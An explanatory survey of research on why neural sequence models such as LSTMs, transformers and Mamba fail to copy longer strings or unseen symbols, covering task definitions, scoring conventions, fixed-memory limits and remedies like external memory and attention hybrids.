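# Why neural sequence models fail to copy longer strings and unseen symbols, and what has been tried

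## What copying asks of a neural network

Copying is a standard test task for neural sequence models, which are networks that take in and produce data as a series of units. The model reads a string followed by a signal to copy, then must write the same string back one unit at a time and stop at the end. Networks often reach perfect or near-perfect scores on strings like those in their training data, but many fail on longer strings or on strings with symbols that were not in the training data.

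*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as follows. The input is a start marker, the L symbols of the source string, an end-of-input marker and a copy marker. The model must then output the same L symbols in order, followed by an end marker. Once the model has copied k symbols, the correct next output is source symbol k + 1 if k is smaller than L, and the end marker if k equals L. A five-letter string therefore requires six correct outputs, and the sixth depends only on whether the copy is complete.

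Some versions of the task differ. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal definition in its proofs that counts errors only in the first L outputs, so it ignores whether the model stops in the right place. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the copy marker with an instruction in words. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that adds a small change of format, in which a large language model copies a comma-separated list of numbers as a Python list.

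### Why researchers study so simple a task

A short program can copy any string using a single rule. The pseudocode in *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) stores each incoming item in the next memory location, goes back to the first location when the delimiter arrives, then reads the locations out in order. It works for any items, and only the size of the memory limits how many it can copy. Graves and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 1 to 20 random binary vectors and asked whether the same networks could copy 100 without further training. They considered generalisation far beyond the training range the hallmark of a compact internal program. A conventional recurrent network deteriorated quickly past length 20. Their own design, which had a separate memory of 128 locations, still copied a sequence of 120 with few errors, and the pseudocode is their summary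 of what it did.

A good score on familiar strings doesn't prove that a network has learned to copy. If a network trains on strings of 5 to 10 letters drawn from a to e, there are about 12.2 million possible strings, and a large enough table of stored answers could cover them all without containing any rule for copying. That table would have no entries for the 6.1 billion strings of 14 letters over the same alphabet. Jelassi and colleagues therefore test on longer strings, which helps to show whether a model has learned the copy operation or only how to copy strings of the sizes it trained on. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) make the same argument about symbols in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* If a model handles symbols that were absent from its training data, it must be using the relations between symbols, since it has no memorised facts about the new ones.

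Copying also matters in practice. Guo and colleagues point out that language models copy whenever they quote code, reuse a retrieved document or carry an answer from their reasoning into the final response. Wen and colleagues describe an AI agent that must copy parameters from a configuration file into a function call, where one wrong character can break the call.

### From tokens to predictions

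A model reads and writes tokens, and its vocabulary is the set of tokens available to it. For the strings over a to e, the simplest vocabulary has eight tokens: the five letters, a start marker, a copy marker and an end marker. Large language models mostly use longer tokens. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that the usual method for forming them starts from small pieces of text and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of rules. A string of ten characters may then reach the model as four or five tokens. Wen and colleagues tested language models on strings of zeros and ones, but for models whose tokenisers tend to merge such digits, they used "000" and "111" as the two symbols instead.

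The network computes with vectors, so it first replaces each token with its embedding, which is a row in a table with one row per vocabulary item. A stack of layers transforms these vectors, and an output layer then gives every vocabulary item a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Many models, including the transformers that *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) studies, reuse the embedding table in the output layer. The score for a token is then the dot product of the final vector with that token's row, which increases as the two vectors point in more similar directions. To write c, the network has to produce a final vector that has a higher dot product with the row for c than with any other row. Copying a symbol therefore requires a usable representation of it at both the input and the output.

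Training adjusts the network's parameters so that it predicts the next token well. If x is the input and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the correct copy, training raises the sum of log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over all steps t. For the string "badce", one term is the log probability of d given the input and the partial copy "ba". The earlier tokens come from the correct copy during training but from the model's own outputs during testing, so a wrong letter in a test becomes part of the context for every later prediction.

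Networks differ in how they access the source string when copying it. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a state of fixed size, which it updates with each token. It can access what it has read only through this state, so the state must hold the whole string by the time the network reaches the copy marker. The LSTM, the conventional recurrent network in the 2014 experiment, works this way. So do newer state space models such as Mamba, which Jelassi and colleagues put in the same class because their memory does not grow with the input.

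A transformer keeps a vector for every token it has read and consults them through attention, a weighted lookup. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, describes it in terms of queries, keys and values, all of them vectors that the network computes from its tokens. The current token supplies a query q, and each token i that the model can consult supplies a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The lookup compares the query with each key and turns the results into weights:

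wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in each key. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. For exact copying, the lookup should put nearly all its weight on a single token. For example, when "ba" has been copied from "badce", that token is the letter d, the third in the source.

The network has to find that d, and Wen and colleagues describe two natural ways to do it. The network can look for the place in the source where the letters just written occur and take the letter after them, or it can work out which position comes next. With a start marker before the string and a single copy marker after it, the position the network needs is always exactly L tokens behind the latest token, where L is the length of the string. That distance is 5 tokens for "badce" and 10 for the longest training strings.

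The formula above contains no information about order, and most transformers add some by means of a positional encoding. Kazemnejad and colleagues compare several, of which three recur in work on copying:

- RoPE (rotary position embedding) rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them.
- ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts from each match a penalty that grows steadily with distance, which favours recent tokens.
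- NoPE adds no explicit encoding, so information about order can come only from the rule that each token draws on itself and the tokens before it.

### Longer strings and new symbols

A copying test can go beyond the training data in two main ways. Length generalisation means correct performance on strings longer than any in training. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) lists copying among the artificial tasks commonly used to measure it. Vocabulary generalisation means correct performance on symbols, or numbers of distinct symbols, that were not in training. Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2025) study both at once in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*. In one of their experiments, the model trains on 10 million strings of 5 to 10 letters, each with at most five different letters, which matches the example of strings over a to e. The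 table lists what can change in a test of such a model.

| Test string | Status of the letters | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| badce | all in training | nothing (in-distribution) |
| badcebbadecaed | all in training | 14 letters, where training stopped at 10 |
| bfade | f is outside the vocabulary | a symbol with no embedding |
| bfade | f is in the vocabulary, but no training string used it | a symbol whose embedding was never trained |
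| bfadec | all six in training, at most five to a string | six distinct letters in one string |

The 14-letter string contains only familiar letters and follows the same copying rule, but it is longer than any string in training. With its markers and its copy, it takes up 31 tokens, compared with 23 for the longest training string, so the network has never processed the last positions. The next letter to copy is 14 tokens back, farther than in any training string. The network must also produce the end marker after 14 letters, later than it did for any training string.

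A short string containing an f raises a different problem, and its severity depends on how the researchers set up the model. If the vocabulary holds only a to e and the markers, the embedding table has no row for f, so the model cannot take f as input and its output layer cannot assign f a score. Işık and Li (2026) describe this in *Names Don't Matter* as a general property of fixed embedding tables. The model will then fail whatever it has learned, so the failure doesn't show whether it learned the copy rule, and researchers have to choose a convention for scoring it.

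The vocabulary may instead include f even though no training string contains it. The model accepts the letter, but its row started as arbitrary numbers and no example trained the network to use it. Land and Bartolo note that training still changes the output rows of absent tokens, because every step lowers the scores of tokens that are not the right answer. Such tokens are common in practice. Google's Gemma 3 models reserve 99 tokens for later use, according to Lazić and colleagues. Land and Bartolo searched a wide range of language models for tokens that had rarely or never occurred in training, and typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as such. They attribute the problem to building the tokeniser and the model separately, often from different data.

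Neural networks can handle an unseen symbol more easily as input than as output. Boix-Adserà and colleagues distinguish tasks where the answer is a number from tasks where the answer is itself a symbol. Deciding whether two unseen symbols are the same is a task of the first kind, and they prove that transformers can learn such tasks if the training data are large and varied enough. Copying is of the second kind, and is harder because the network must both track the new symbol and output a token that was never the right answer in training.

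In the last row of the table, every letter has a trained embedding, and only the number of different letters is new. Işık and colleagues built a comparison model for this case, with embeddings for all the letters in the test. They reassigned the letters at random throughout training, so that every embedding was trained while no single string contained more than five distinct letters. If such a model fails on "bfadec", a missing or untrained embedding cannot be the reason. But a string with eleven different letters is also longer than anything in training, because it has at least eleven letters. To isolate the effect of vocabulary, Işık and colleagues ran another experiment whose training strings covered every length in the test, from 3 to 30, again with at most five distinct letters.

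A string can be hard to copy even when its length and symbols are familiar. For example, random sampling from a five-letter alphabet almost never produces "aaaaaaaa". Guo and colleagues found that standard transformers failed on long repetitive strings even at lengths within the training range.

### Interchangeable tokens

The letters in a copying task have no meaning of their own. Işık and colleagues call such tokens interchangeable. The tokens are distinct, but renaming them among themselves does not change what an example means. Bound variables in logic and programming are the usual case. In the lambda calculus, a notation for functions, λx.x + 1 and λy.y + 1 both stand for the function that adds 1 to its argument.

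An alpha-renaming is a one-to-one renaming of the interchangeable tokens that leaves all other tokens alone and changes input and output together. In the copying example, the five letters are interchangeable but the markers are not, since exchanging b with the end marker would produce a different task. Swapping a and c turns "badce" into "bcdae" in both the input and the correct output. Once the vocabulary includes f, a renaming can also replace e with f and give "badcf". A copying program handles all these strings in the same way. In a related task, the model has to return whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a token. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) makes the point that a model generalizes to tokens absent from training on this task if it relies on the relations between tokens and not on their identities. Whether trained networks work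 like this is closely related to the older question of variable binding, which asks whether a network can tie an arbitrary value to a role.

Outside formal tasks, symbols are not always interchangeable. Işık and colleagues give the example of two variables named for an electricity bill and a water bill, which may be interchangeable to the computer that runs the code but mean different things to a human reader. Even where every symbol is interchangeable, the standard design makes renaming awkward. Işık and Li explain that embeddings have to differ so that the network can tell b from c, but any use of the particular numbers in those embeddings ties the network's behaviour to the symbols it trained on.

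## How copying tests are built and scored

A model's score on a copying test depends on which strings the test contains and how researchers count errors. These choices differ between studies, and some of them greatly affect the score.

### The grid of lengths and vocabularies

Işık and colleagues arrange their test strings in a grid by length and number of distinct characters, both ranging from 3 to 30. A string can't have more distinct characters than its length, so only 406 of the 784 cells are possible. Each of these contains 100 strings, for a total of 40,600. A heatmap shows the average error in each cell, with a box marking the training range.

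When the training strings have 5 to 10 letters and at most five distinct letters, the box covers a small corner of the grid. The cells divide up as follows.

| Length | Distinct letters | Cells | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 3 to 5 | 18 | nothing |
| 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 3 | shorter strings |
| 11 to 30 | 3 to 5 | 60 | longer strings |
| 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 | 15 | more distinct letters |
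| 11 to 30 | 6 to 30 | 310 | longer strings and more distinct letters |

The overall average weights every cell equally, so it mostly measures whether a model can handle long strings and extra letters at the same time. Only 15 of the 406 cells test extra letters at a familiar length. A model that can't copy strings longer than ten letters will do badly on 370 cells, however well it handles new symbols. The heatmap is therefore much more informative than the average.

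Filling the grid cell by cell also produces strings that random sampling would miss. A string of 30 letters drawn at random from a 30-letter alphabet has about 19 distinct letters on average, and almost never has all 30.

The grid starts at three distinct characters, so it contains no strings like "aaaaaaaa" or "abababab". Other researchers do build such strings. Guo and colleagues pick a random letter, repeat it for a random number of steps (101 on average), then pick again, until the string has the required length. They also test strings of a single repeated letter. Wen and colleagues start from one random symbol and repeatedly write the string twice with a random symbol in between, so "0" might become "010" and then "0101010". In another of their tests, one of the two symbols is usually much more common than the other.

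Wen and colleagues trained small transformers on strings made from two equally likely symbols. The models copied new strings of this kind perfectly but did poorly when one symbol was more common. A test using only the first kind of string would not have revealed this failure.

### Exact match, per-token accuracy and edit distance

Exact match counts an output as correct only if every token is right. Per-token accuracy is the share of positions with the right token. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the correct string. These measures can give very different results for the same output, as these possible outputs for the string "badce" show.

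| Output | Exact match | Exact match on the first five letters | Letters right by position | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| badce | yes | yes | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| badca | no | no | 4 of 5 | 1 |
| adce | no | no | 0 of 5 | 1 |
| badcee | no | yes | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| badcebadce | no | yes | 5 of 5 | 5 |
| (nothing) | no | no | 0 of 5 | 5 |

If a model copies "badce" as "adce", it has dropped only the first letter, but every remaining letter is in the wrong position. Per-token accuracy is therefore zero, while edit distance counts one error.

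Exact match gets harder as strings get longer. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability 0.999 and its errors are independent. It copies a whole string of L tokens correctly with probability 0.999^L, which is 99% for 10 tokens, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. At 1,000 tokens, the same model has a per-token accuracy of 99.9%, an exact match of 37% and an average edit distance of about 1. To reach 99% exact match at that length, it could make only about one error per 100,000 tokens.

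Exact-match accuracy falls with string length even when the error rate per token is small and constant, so a falling curve is weak evidence that a model has lost the copying rule at some length. Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether the error rate per token rises with length.

Real errors are seldom independent, but a similar formula holds without that assumption. Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari (2026), in *ROTE*, a benchmark for how well networks memorise symbol sequences, write εⱼ for the probability of an error at step j when all earlier steps were right. The probability of an exact output of k tokens is then

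(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − εₖ)

and the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the ε's.

Edit distance gives partial credit, but a distance of 5 is a total failure on a five-letter string and a modest one on a string of 30. Chen and colleagues use normalised distances, which make short and long strings easier to compare. Raw edit distance also has no upper limit if the model keeps writing. When Guo and colleagues asked the language model Qwen3.5 to copy 300 b's, one answer ran to 79,984 characters, an edit distance of at least 79,684. An empty answer would have scored 300.

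A model that always gave an empty answer would have a mean edit distance of 21.0 on the grid, because the average string length over the 406 cells is exactly 21. Two settings in Işık and colleagues' hyperparameter search for their own method scored worse than this, at 21.5 and 22.9.

Guo and colleagues require the end marker for an exact match, but for one comparison model they also scored the letters and the marker separately. On strings of 2,000 identical letters, this model predicted every letter correctly but never predicted the end marker where it belonged. Its exact match is therefore 0% with the marker and 100% without it. These copies would count as correct under the definition in Jelassi and colleagues' proofs, which covers only the first L outputs. Scoring without the marker is reasonable for testing whether a model can find the next letter, but the researcher then does part of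 the model's task by cutting off the output at the right place.

### Teacher forcing and free generation

Under teacher forcing, the researcher supplies the correct earlier letters at every step and checks only the next prediction. In free generation, the model continues from its own output, as it would in use. Işık and colleagues use free generation and take the highest-scoring token at each step. Guo and colleagues use teacher forcing in their experiments with small models.

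Teacher forcing does not change exact-match scores, as long as the model always takes its highest-scoring token. If every prediction is right when the earlier letters are correct, the model also writes the first letter correctly on its own, which gives it the correct context for the second letter, and so on up to the end marker. If some prediction is wrong under teacher forcing, the copy the model generates on its own goes wrong at the first such step. The exact-match results of Guo and colleagues are therefore no easier to achieve than results from free generation.

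A model can reach high per-token accuracy without copying, especially on repetitive strings. In strings with runs of 101 letters on average, the next letter matches the previous one about 99% of the time. A rule that ignored the source and repeated the letter it had just received would score about 99% under teacher forcing, but in free generation it would write one letter forever. On 2,000-letter strings of this kind, the comparison model that never stopped on identical letters got 99.0% of the letters right but no string entirely right. This doesn't prove that it used such a rule, but the 99.0% isn't evidence that it copied either.

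Chen and colleagues measured both kinds of performance on a related task, in which a network learns a repeating pattern and then continues it for 100 symbols from its own predictions. They compared networks of similar size on their most complex patterns. RWKV, a network with a recurrent memory, had a slightly lower average prediction loss under teacher forcing than two older recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU. But the LSTM and GRU each reproduced all 100 symbols in all eight tests, while RWKV did so in five. The size of the gap is uncertain because each network had only eight tests, several of them on the same pattern. Still, the example shows that a network can predict the next symbol well and produce unstable output when it runs on its own predictions.

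Free generation also shows what happens after a mistake. A model that writes one wrong letter and then continues from the right place has an edit distance of 1. If the wrong letter makes it lose its place, the distance can be almost as large as the length of the remaining string. Teacher forcing hides this difference because it gives the model the correct preceding letters at every step.

### When the model cannot read the string

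Işık and colleagues' simplest baseline is a transformer with a fixed embedding table for five letters, so it can't process strings with six or more distinct letters. For these strings, they assume the output is empty. Turning an empty output into the correct string takes one insertion per letter, so the edit distance equals the length of the string.

The effect of this rule on the grid is easy to work out. Strings with three, four or five distinct letters fill 28 + 27 + 26 = 81 cells, and the other 325 are unsupported. For each length L from 6 to 30 there are L − 5 unsupported cells, each with an assigned distance of L. These distances add up to 7,150, or 22 per cell on average. On the supported cells, the baseline had a measured mean edit distance of 0.51. Its mean over the whole grid would be

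(81 × 0.51 + 325 × 22) / 406 ≈ 17.7

More than 99% of this total comes from the convention. If the baseline had copied every supported string perfectly, its mean would still be 17.6, so the mean barely measures how well the model copies the strings it can read.

Işık and colleagues report the 0.51 but not the 17.7, and they state that the 0.51 covers only strings with up to five distinct characters. The assigned distances appear in the heatmap but are left out of the mean.

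The five-letter baseline's mean of 0.51 is hard to compare with the other results because it covers only 81 cells, leaving out every string with more than five distinct letters. The means for the other three models cover all 406 cells. The paper's own method, which builds part of each embedding from random numbers, has a mean of 0.38, and the two baselines with enlarged vocabularies have means of 4.93 and 1.85. The five-letter baseline seems to beat both enlarged-vocabulary baselines, but a fair comparison would need the scores of all four models on the same 81 cells.

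The empty-output rule makes a practical limit visible in the heatmap, since a five-letter model is no use to someone who needs to copy a string with a sixth letter. But it also makes assigned failures look the same as measured ones. This is clearest in the larger version of the experiment, where training strings have 20 to 80 characters, with up to 20 distinct ones. According to their project page, Işık and colleagues extended the vocabulary to 160 characters in this test. In the paper, every baseline copied perfectly at the vocabulary sizes it supported, so all of the error in the fixed-embedding model's heatmap is assigned and reflects only the number of rows in its embedding table.

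Another way to handle unsupported strings is to leave their scores out of the table. In a table of results on logic problems, Işık and Li mark a fixed-vocabulary model's scores on larger vocabularies as not applicable, so readers can't mistake those entries for measurements. But they also omit the model's average over a test grid that included some problems within its vocabulary, leaving out information they could have reported.

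Another option is an unknown-symbol token, a single vocabulary item that stands for every unlisted symbol. The model could then receive "bfadec" as "b?adec" and copy it with one wrong letter, where the empty-output rule assigns a distance of 6. Unlisted letters would be indistinguishable, so "fg" and "gf" would become the same input. Suppose that five letters in every unsupported string are known and that all letters are equally frequent. A perfect copier with an unknown-symbol token would then average about 10.4 edits per string over the grid, compared with 17.6 for an equally good copier under the empty-output rule, a difference due only to the change of convention.

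Researchers can also include the extra letters in the vocabulary and leave their embedding rows untrained. The model then produces an output for every string, so researchers don't have to assume a score. But a failure could come from the untrained rows rather than from a missing copy rule. Işık and colleagues tested neither this option nor an unknown-symbol token.

The tests did include the two baselines with enlarged vocabularies. One was trained on strings from a 30-letter alphabet, and the other is the comparison model described earlier, which never saw more than five distinct letters in one string. Both can read the whole grid, so their errors are real copying errors. They are the most informative comparison for a new method, although the first has an easier task because some of its training strings contain more distinct letters.

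Reporting both the share of cells the model can read, here 81 of 406, and its score on those cells would distinguish inputs it cannot accept from inputs it accepts but fails on. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, Qwen3.5 returned 112 empty outputs, all on repetitive strings that it could take as input, so counting them as failures is correct.

### Training runs and sample sizes

Training the same network from different random seeds can produce very different scores. Işık and colleagues train each model at least three times and report the best run, while Guo and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation over three runs. Near the end of Guo and colleagues' training range, on strings of 1,993 identical letters, a transformer with RoPE had a mean exact match of 0.257 and a standard deviation of 0.367. Since no run can score below zero, the best run must have scored about 0.68, so reporting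 the best run instead of the mean would raise the result from 26% to 68%.

The best run helps show whether a design can learn to copy at all, while the mean is a better guide to what to expect from training it once. Comparing best runs can be misleading when the designs had unequal numbers of attempts. On the smaller copying task, Işık and colleagues trained 277 models with their own method. They tried three settings for each enlarged-vocabulary baseline, which at three runs per setting means at least nine models per baseline. They chose the best models on separate validation strings, so the test strings did not influence the choice, but the best of 277 still has an advantage over the best of about nine.

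The loss function and normalisation also affect which baseline scores better. With one combination of the two, the baseline with at most five letters per string had a mean edit distance of 1.9 on the validation strings, and the one trained on a 30-letter alphabet had 6.1. With both features switched off, the figures were 12.9 and 5.5. Işık and colleagues call the significance of the differences between their models "highly questionable". Işık and Li later dropped the small task because its results varied too much, and used only the larger one. Every model they tested on it had an edit distance of 0.0, so the task is too easy to rank them.

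The number of test strings also limits precision. Wen et al. and Guo et al. both test large language models on 50 strings per condition. If a model copies half of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is about ±14 percentage points. A ten-point gap between two models at one length could easily be due to chance, though a steady decline in accuracy over several lengths is more convincing.

The spacing of the test lengths can also hide a failure. Wen and colleagues average over wide ranges, such as 2,048 to 4,094 symbols. Guo and colleagues tested one of their small models at every eighth length up to 10,000 and saw its accuracy on random strings collapse between 5,000 and 5,008 letters. Averaging over a wide range would have made this collapse look like a moderate decline.

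### Tokenisers and chatbot replies

The length of a string given to a large language model can depend on whether it is measured in letters or tokens. Guo and colleagues point out that one of OpenAI's tokenisers splits a run of 300 b's into 75 tokens of four b's each, and a run of 302 into the same 75 tokens plus one for "bb". The model has to reproduce the right number of four-letter tokens, and if it writes one too few, the edit distance is 4 in letters but 1 in tokens. Another tokeniser might split the run differently, so two models given the same 300 letters may have to copy different numbers of tokens.

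Wen and colleagues avoid some tokenisation problems by choosing symbols to suit the tokenisers. One of their tests uses the letters a and b for every model, because all the tokenisers treat them as separate tokens. In another, some models get "000" and "111" instead of "0" and "1", which keeps the number of symbols comparable but triples the number of characters for those models.

Chatbots are harder to score because their replies may contain more than the copy. Guo and colleagues instruct the models to output only the string, but their scoring program allows for some extra text. It removes any marked reasoning, splits the reply into lines, and strips quotation marks, spaces and introductory phrases. It then considers only the lines made up entirely of lowercase letters and picks the one closest in length to the correct string. If there are no such lines, it takes the last line.

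The scoring program uses the length of the correct answer to choose one line of the model's output, and it scores only that line. This keeps a polite introduction from counting as a copying error, but it also favors a model that writes several attempts on separate lines. If a model copies 300 letters correctly but breaks them over two lines, the program marks the answer wrong because it scores only one of the lines.

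## The limit set by a fixed-size memory

A network can copy a string by compressing all of it into one state and then reading it back out. The LSTM and Mamba have to work this way because the state is all they keep of the input. Jelassi and colleagues describe all such models with an update function, which combines the current state and the next token into a new state, and an output function, which turns the state into a token. During copying, the model passes each token it outputs to the update function.

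The model's state at the copy marker therefore determines everything it writes afterward. If two different strings leave the model in the same state, it produces the same output for both, and at least one of the copies is wrong. A model with |S| possible states can therefore copy at most |S| strings of a given length. There are D^L strings of length L over an alphabet of D symbols, so the model's error rate on uniformly random strings is at least 1 − |S|/D^L.

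Suppose the state consists of ten bits, which gives it 1,024 possible values, and the strings use the letters a to e.

| Length | Possible strings | Most the model can copy | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 | 625 | 0% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 1,024 | 67.2% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 1,024 | 93.4% |
| 8 | 390,625 | 1,024 | 99.7% |

Once the state is full, each extra letter divides the best possible accuracy by five. Avoiding this takes about 2.3 more bits of state per letter, so the memory has to grow in proportion to the string's length. Adding parameters doesn't help, because they are the same for every input. A transformer avoids the limit by keeping a vector for every token, but its memory use and computation per token grow with the input.

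### Copying experiments with the LSTM and Mamba

Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy random strings of the 26 letters. The transformers and Mamba models had about 160 million parameters, and the LSTM had about 40 million because that was the largest LSTM they managed to train. With strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba needed about ten times as many training examples as the transformers, and the LSTM needed about 100 times as many. With strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many as the transformers, and the LSTM never learned the task.

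They then trained all the models on strings of up to 50 letters until each one copied such strings perfectly, and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The exact-match accuracy of the LSTM and Mamba fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. The transformers' accuracy declined much more gradually, at a rate that depended on the positional encoding.

The counting argument can't explain this collapse. A string of 1,000 random letters contains about 4,700 bits of information. The Mamba model had 24 layers, each with a state of at least 1,024 × 32 numbers, for a total of more than 786,000. Even if each number stored only one usable bit, the model's state could hold over 160,000 letters.

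The recurrent models could also handle longer inputs when they didn't have to store the whole string. In a related task, the models received a string and a short run of symbols from it, and had to write the symbols that follow the run. When the run came after the string, the models had to store the whole string first, and the recurrent models did poorly beyond their training lengths. When the run came first, they could ignore everything that didn't match, and they generalised perfectly.

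The same gap appeared in language models. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba models of similar size, trained on the same data with the same tokeniser. The prompt contained a passage twice, followed by its first word, and the model had to complete a third copy. The smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, did far better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, although Mamba was generally slightly better at predicting ordinary text. Shuffling the words reduced accuracy in both families, but more in Mamba, and the largest Mamba copied no shuffled string of 300 tokens correctly. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that natural text is easier for Mamba because it is easier to compress, but note that the large Mamba models had enough bits in their state to hold the passages.

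### Failures well below the limit

An LSTM can fail on a string that takes up almost none of its memory. In *Machine Learning on Sequential Data Using a Recurrent Weighted Average*, Ostmeyer and Cowell (2017) gave a network ten symbols from a set of eight, followed by a long stretch of blanks. The network had to repeat the symbols when a delimiter appeared among the blanks. The ten symbols carry 30 bits, and the LSTM had 250 cells. With about 100 blanks, the LSTM needed over 10,000 training steps to beat the baseline of always answering "blank". With about 1,000 blanks, it had barely beaten that baseline after 50,000 training steps, while a recurrent network that kept a running average over all earlier time steps beat it after about 3,000. Ostmeyer and Cowell did not tune either network, so a better LSTM result may be possible, but storage space was not the obstacle. The LSTM had to retain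 the information through hundreds of updates, and the training signal had to pass back through the same time steps.

Mamba's difficulties also come partly from training. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, found that a small Mamba that had failed to learn copying relied mostly on recent input. They changed its initial weights so that the state decayed very little at the start of training and the vectors for writing to the state resembled those for reading from it. With a state of the same size, a four-layer Mamba then learned within a few hundred steps to copy, with reasonable accuracy, strings twice as long as those it was trained on.

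Model size still affects how well Mamba learns to copy. In *Exploring the Limitations of Mamba in COPY and CoT Reasoning* (2024), a Mamba with 135 million parameters learned to copy, though more slowly than a transformer of similar size. Reducing its hidden size slowed learning more than removing layers did, and a version with a smaller hidden size and extra layers never learned the task. A smaller hidden size reduces both the state and the number of parameters, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

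### External memory

An early remedy was to give the network a separate memory with addressable locations. The Neural Turing Machine of Graves and colleagues has a controller network and a table of 128 rows, each holding 20 numbers in the copying experiment. To write, the controller assigns a weight to each row, partly erases the rows with high weights and adds a new vector to them. To read, it takes a weighted sum of the rows. It can set the weights by content, according to how closely each row resembles a given vector, or by location, shifting the previous weights to the next row.

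After training, the weights fell almost entirely on one row at a time. The network used content to return to the first row and used location to move from row to row. Items in different rows barely interfere with one another, and reading the hundredth item takes the same operation as reading the tenth.

Graves and colleagues trained the network on sequences of up to 20 vectors and showed its output for sequences of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 120. It made very few mistakes up to 50. At 120, it made a few more local errors and wrote one vector twice, which pushed every later vector back by one place. The correct part at the start of the LSTM's copy became shorter as the sequence grew, so longer inputs also caused errors in the earliest items. These were single examples, so they don't give an error rate.

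The table is also a fixed-size memory, so the counting argument still applies. Past 128 items, the write position wrapped around and the network overwrote its earliest entries. However, adding rows does not require more parameters.

### Newer recurrent models

Many recent recurrent designs store pairs of vectors in a matrix instead of in separate rows. In the simplest version, called linear attention, the layer adds the product kᵢvᵢᵀ of each token's key and value to its state. Reading the state with a query q returns

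Σᵢ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ

In a transformer, softmax can reduce the weight of poor matches to almost nothing. Linear attention has no softmax, so every stored key that partly matches the query adds some of its value to the result. These unwanted contributions accumulate as the layer stores more.

In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) analysed this interference in a simplified Mamba that must return the value paired with a given key. They proved that reliable recall needs a state whose size grows in proportion to N log V, where N is the number of pairs and V is the vocabulary size. The counting argument gives a bound of the same form, since a string of L symbols carries L log D bits.

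Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much a trained layer can hold by training single layers of six linear-attention designs to copy random tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. The layers reproduced about one token for every 30 numbers in the state. Each token carries 12 bits, and 30 numbers of 32 bits each can hold 960, so the layers achieved about an eightieth of the theoretical limit. A larger layer, with a vocabulary of 32,000, copied 91% of 4,096 random tokens correctly and got about 350 wrong. This test was lenient because it used teacher forcing and froze the state while the layer produced the copy.

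Lindqvist and Orvieto also trained language models of about 340 million parameters on ordinary web text and tested them on copying passages, again with teacher forcing. On passages of 2,048 tokens, the transformer predicted 95.4% of the copy correctly. DeltaNet, a linear-attention model that can revise what it has stored under a key, predicted 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet was close to the 50% it could reach by guessing from the preceding words, without having seen the passage. The transformer fell to 33% at this length because the passage and its copy together exceeded the length it had trained on.

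After training directly on copying passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored 99.8% at 4,096 with the same state size as before. The transformer was perfect up to that length but dropped to 3% at 8,192, while DeltaNet still scored 62% at 16,384. A model with a fixed-size state can therefore copy further beyond its training lengths than a transformer with RoPE, the reverse of the 2024 result for Mamba. The result is weaker evidence of exact copying, since 99.8% accuracy on 4,096 tokens still means about eight errors per passage. The training also lowered DeltaNet's accuracy on text it had not just seen, from 49.4% to 22.4%.

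Training on ordinary text does little to teach a model exact recall. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's sample, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare token pair that had appeared earlier in the same text. When they repeated some sentences during training and gave more weight to tokens that depend on distant context, their best recurrent model extracted 48.9% of the requested facts from documents, compared with 52.1% for a transformer with standard training.

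Large pretrained models can fail even when they need to store very little. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, gave two Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, a name followed by a phone book. The models had to retain only one number, but their accuracy fell as the phone book grew. Marking the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled the 8-billion model's accuracy on long phone books. Yarden and colleagues traced the problem to the gates, which control how strongly each token changes the state. Some of the layers that needed to store the number came too early in the network for their gates to receive the information that an entry matched the name. Raising the gate values for the ten digits by hand made accuracy nearly perfect. Copying a whole string doesn't require selecting one entry, so this delay can't fully explain copying failures.

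### Hybrids with attention layers

The most effective remedy so far is to add some attention layers to a recurrent model. Trockman and colleagues replaced one layer of an eight-layer Mamba with attention and trained the model on strings of 50 symbols. It copied strings of 50 and 100 symbols perfectly, because the attention layer learned to attend directly to the next symbol to copy.

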